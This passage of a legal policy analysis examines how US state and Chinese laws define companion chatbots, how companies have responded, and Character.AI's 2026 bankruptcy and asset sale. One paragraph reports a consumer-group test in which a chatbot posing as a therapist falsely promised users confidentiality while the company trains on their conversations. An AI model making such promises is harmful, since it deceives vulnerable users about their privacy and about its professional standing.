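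Removing Nell's name, face and voice, the features most people would think of first as humanlike, changes none of the entries. A nameless program that writes "I missed you" can still sustain a relationship. In the six-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, a set of changes that included a human name raised users' ratings of how humanlike the AI seemed by about as much as a set that included friendly follow-up questions. New York's 2025 law nevertheless depends partly on such questions and ignores the name. Legislators can defend this choice if their concern is attachment, because a question, unlike a name, draws the user into another exchange.

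A chatbot's persona matters more under some rules than others. A human name and photograph make it more likely that a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. If a reasonable person would be misled, California requires a notice to adults, and Maine requires one in trade. Giving the chatbot a title such as "Dr" can break a licensing law. In an injury lawsuit, the name, photograph or title could be evidence of how the company presented its product.

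Marketing has little effect on which rules apply to Nell. New advertisements alone would not qualify it for New York's exemption for productivity tools, which also depends on design. Marketing matters much more for Dr Nell. Tennessee's law would no longer apply if the company dropped the title and the word "therapist" and the chatbot stopped claiming to be a therapist. Illinois and Maine could still object that the conversations were therapy.

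Dropping the title might not solve every problem, because a chatbot with a therapist persona may still make a therapist's promises. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' conversations. The promise could mislead even someone who knew the therapist was software.

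### Intent, capability and perception

These entries rely on three kinds of legal test, based on what the developer intended or advertised, what the system can do, and what a reasonable user would believe. Each has its own loophole and also covers some systems that legislators probably did not have in mind.

Some rules depend on what a company intended, including the "designed to simulate" wording in Oregon and New York, Tennessee's rule on advertising and the federal definition of a medical device. A company can try to avoid these rules by being careful about what it writes down. If its instructions tell the model to behave like a devoted friend, a plaintiff has good evidence of design. Training the model on whatever keeps users talking may produce the same behaviour and leave the company with a better defence. Courts could infer intent from results the company measured and kept, but they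 would need its internal records.

Intent tests can also cover harmless products. For example, a language-practice app that simulates a pen friend might remember the learner's family, ask in French how she felt when her sister moved out, and carry on the conversation for months. It would meet all three of New York's conditions, and none of the exemptions in the 2025 law clearly fits it. Oregon would exempt it if teaching were its sole purpose.

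Capability tests, as in California and Washington, are harder to avoid through careful wording. Bass, Berry & Sims expects more chatbots to qualify as their abilities expand, whatever their makers sell them for. A company can avoid coverage by limiting the chatbot's memory or confining it to an exempt use. The tests also burden systems that could be companions but mostly are not. An accountant who uses such a system only for spreadsheets would legally be using a companion chatbot, and would see Washington's notice every three hours during a long session.

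Lawyers disagree about how far Washington's law reaches. LexBlog calls its scope arguably broader than Oregon's, while Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* infers from the many exclusions that legislators wanted a narrow definition. The two readings can be reconciled, because the definition is broad but the exclusions remove customer service, games and school tools from it. A general assistant with memory fits none of these exclusions.

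Capability is also hard to measure, because how humanlike a chatbot seems depends on what the user wants from it and how long they talk. An inspector who asked a chatbot ten questions about tax would conclude that it could not sustain a relationship, while one who spent two weeks telling it about a divorce might conclude that it could.

Rules that depend on whether people could mistake an AI for a human are the easiest to satisfy. Under Maine's disclosure law and California's notice rule for adults, one clear notice is enough. These rules apply to an automated phone line whose natural voice fools callers, even if it harms no one, but they do little for the people companion laws are mainly meant to protect, since most of Nell's users already know that Nell is a program.

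The result of a perception test can also change while the product stays the same. Better synthetic voices make people easier to mislead, but as people get used to chatbots, a reasonable person becomes harder to mislead, so a design that needed a notice in 2023 might not need one in 2030. Yet Freire and colleagues reported that frequent users attribute consciousness to chatbots more readily. A test of whether users mistake a chatbot for a human being could therefore become easier to pass while perceived personhood grows. Users' belief that a system has a mind does not trigger any of the rules in the first table.

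Legislators can combine the tests. A capability test suits a law requiring a suicide protocol, because a broad definition does less damage there than in a ban. A ban is better based on evidence of what the company designed or how the chatbot actually behaves.

### What companies have changed so far

In the documented cases, companies have mostly responded to the laws by shutting out groups of users or withdrawing whole features, while leaving the conversational style of their remaining chatbots unchanged. From the wording of the laws alone, one would expect smaller adjustments, such as removing emotional questions for users in New York or shortening the chatbot's memory in Washington.

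Where and when companies change their products can suggest whether a law caused the change. Some therapy apps blocked users only in states that had banned AI therapy, which is hard to explain except by those laws. ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew humanlike characters on or just before 15 July 2026, when China's Measures took effect. The timing suggests that the law was the cause, although the companies may have welcomed a reason to drop features that made little money.

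Character.AI is a less clear case. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would remove open-ended chats for anyone under 18 from 24 November, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) linked the decision to lawsuits and regulatory pressure. California's governor had signed the state's companion chatbot law on 13 October.

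The California law cannot fully explain Character.AI's ban, because neither that law nor New York's 2025 law requires one, and the ban applies to all minors, not just those in the two states. Fear of further lawsuits, bad publicity or harsher laws fits the decision better than compliance does, but we cannot tell from the timing which of these motives drove it.

The decision also did not make the characters less humanlike. Emilie, the supposed psychiatrist in Pennsylvania's lawsuit, was still available to adults in April 2026. Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026, arguing that its restriction was not a complete ban and that its age checks were ineffective. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. The company therefore lost its younger users' business but still faced claims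 over their safety.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Accounts of why Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 differ mainly in emphasis. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company mentioned "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". A court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) listed high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) also stresses how quickly the company was spending money.

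Cost looks like the larger cause of the bankruptcy, since the company was losing money on its ordinary business and would have been in trouble without any lawsuits. The legal pressure probably made it harder to raise money, but the bankruptcy doesn't prove that liability law drives companion apps out of business.

For people with claims against the company, how it sells its assets matters more than why it failed. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the bankrupt company. According to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances" as far as the law allows. The buyer would then generally owe nothing for injuries that happened under the old owner, and injured users would have to seek a share of the sale price.

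In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with an offer of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney won a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims the company holds, for $20 million. The cash from both deals comes to $44.7 million, less than the reported debts.

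Injured users would normally be unsecured creditors, who are paid after lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy. If, for example, $20 million were left for unsecured creditors owed $80 million, each would receive 25 cents on the dollar. A family with a $1 million claim would get $250,000, unless an insurer paid the rest.

Families who sued early may have done better. Open Class Actions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* reports that *Garcia* and four related cases settled in principle on confidential terms in January 2026, nine months before the bankruptcy. Others have no common fund to claim from. According to Jones, the court dismissed *Garcia* in October, after the settlement.

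Later claimants have a strong reason to sue companies that are not bankrupt. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but does not normally protect other defendants, such as Google or the founders. In *Garcia*, the judge let claims against Google continue partly because Google had allegedly supplied the app's humanlike language model. That theory could be worth much more to a family when the company that ran the app has no money. But in a state where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, Google's share might still be small.

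State officials have a different aim, which may conflict with compensation. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They say the company's data includes more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors. The company replies that the buyer will not receive under-18s' accounts or data. But deleting a conversation does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

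The states therefore asked the court on 20 November to exclude sensitive data, and models trained on it, from the sale. They cited orders in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy such models, including one from 2022 over children's data collected by a weight-loss service. Jones supports this approach. But if the judge agreed, the app would be worth less, and the injured families would share a smaller sum with the other creditors.

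The court scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. Washington's and Oregon's companion laws and New York's second law take effect on 1 January 2027. In New York, the new owner will have to check users' ages or remove 12 features for everyone, including any suggestion that a character is human, even in fiction. Because the app's appeal depends on fictional people, the law gives the owner a strong reason to check ages rather than make the characters less humanlike.
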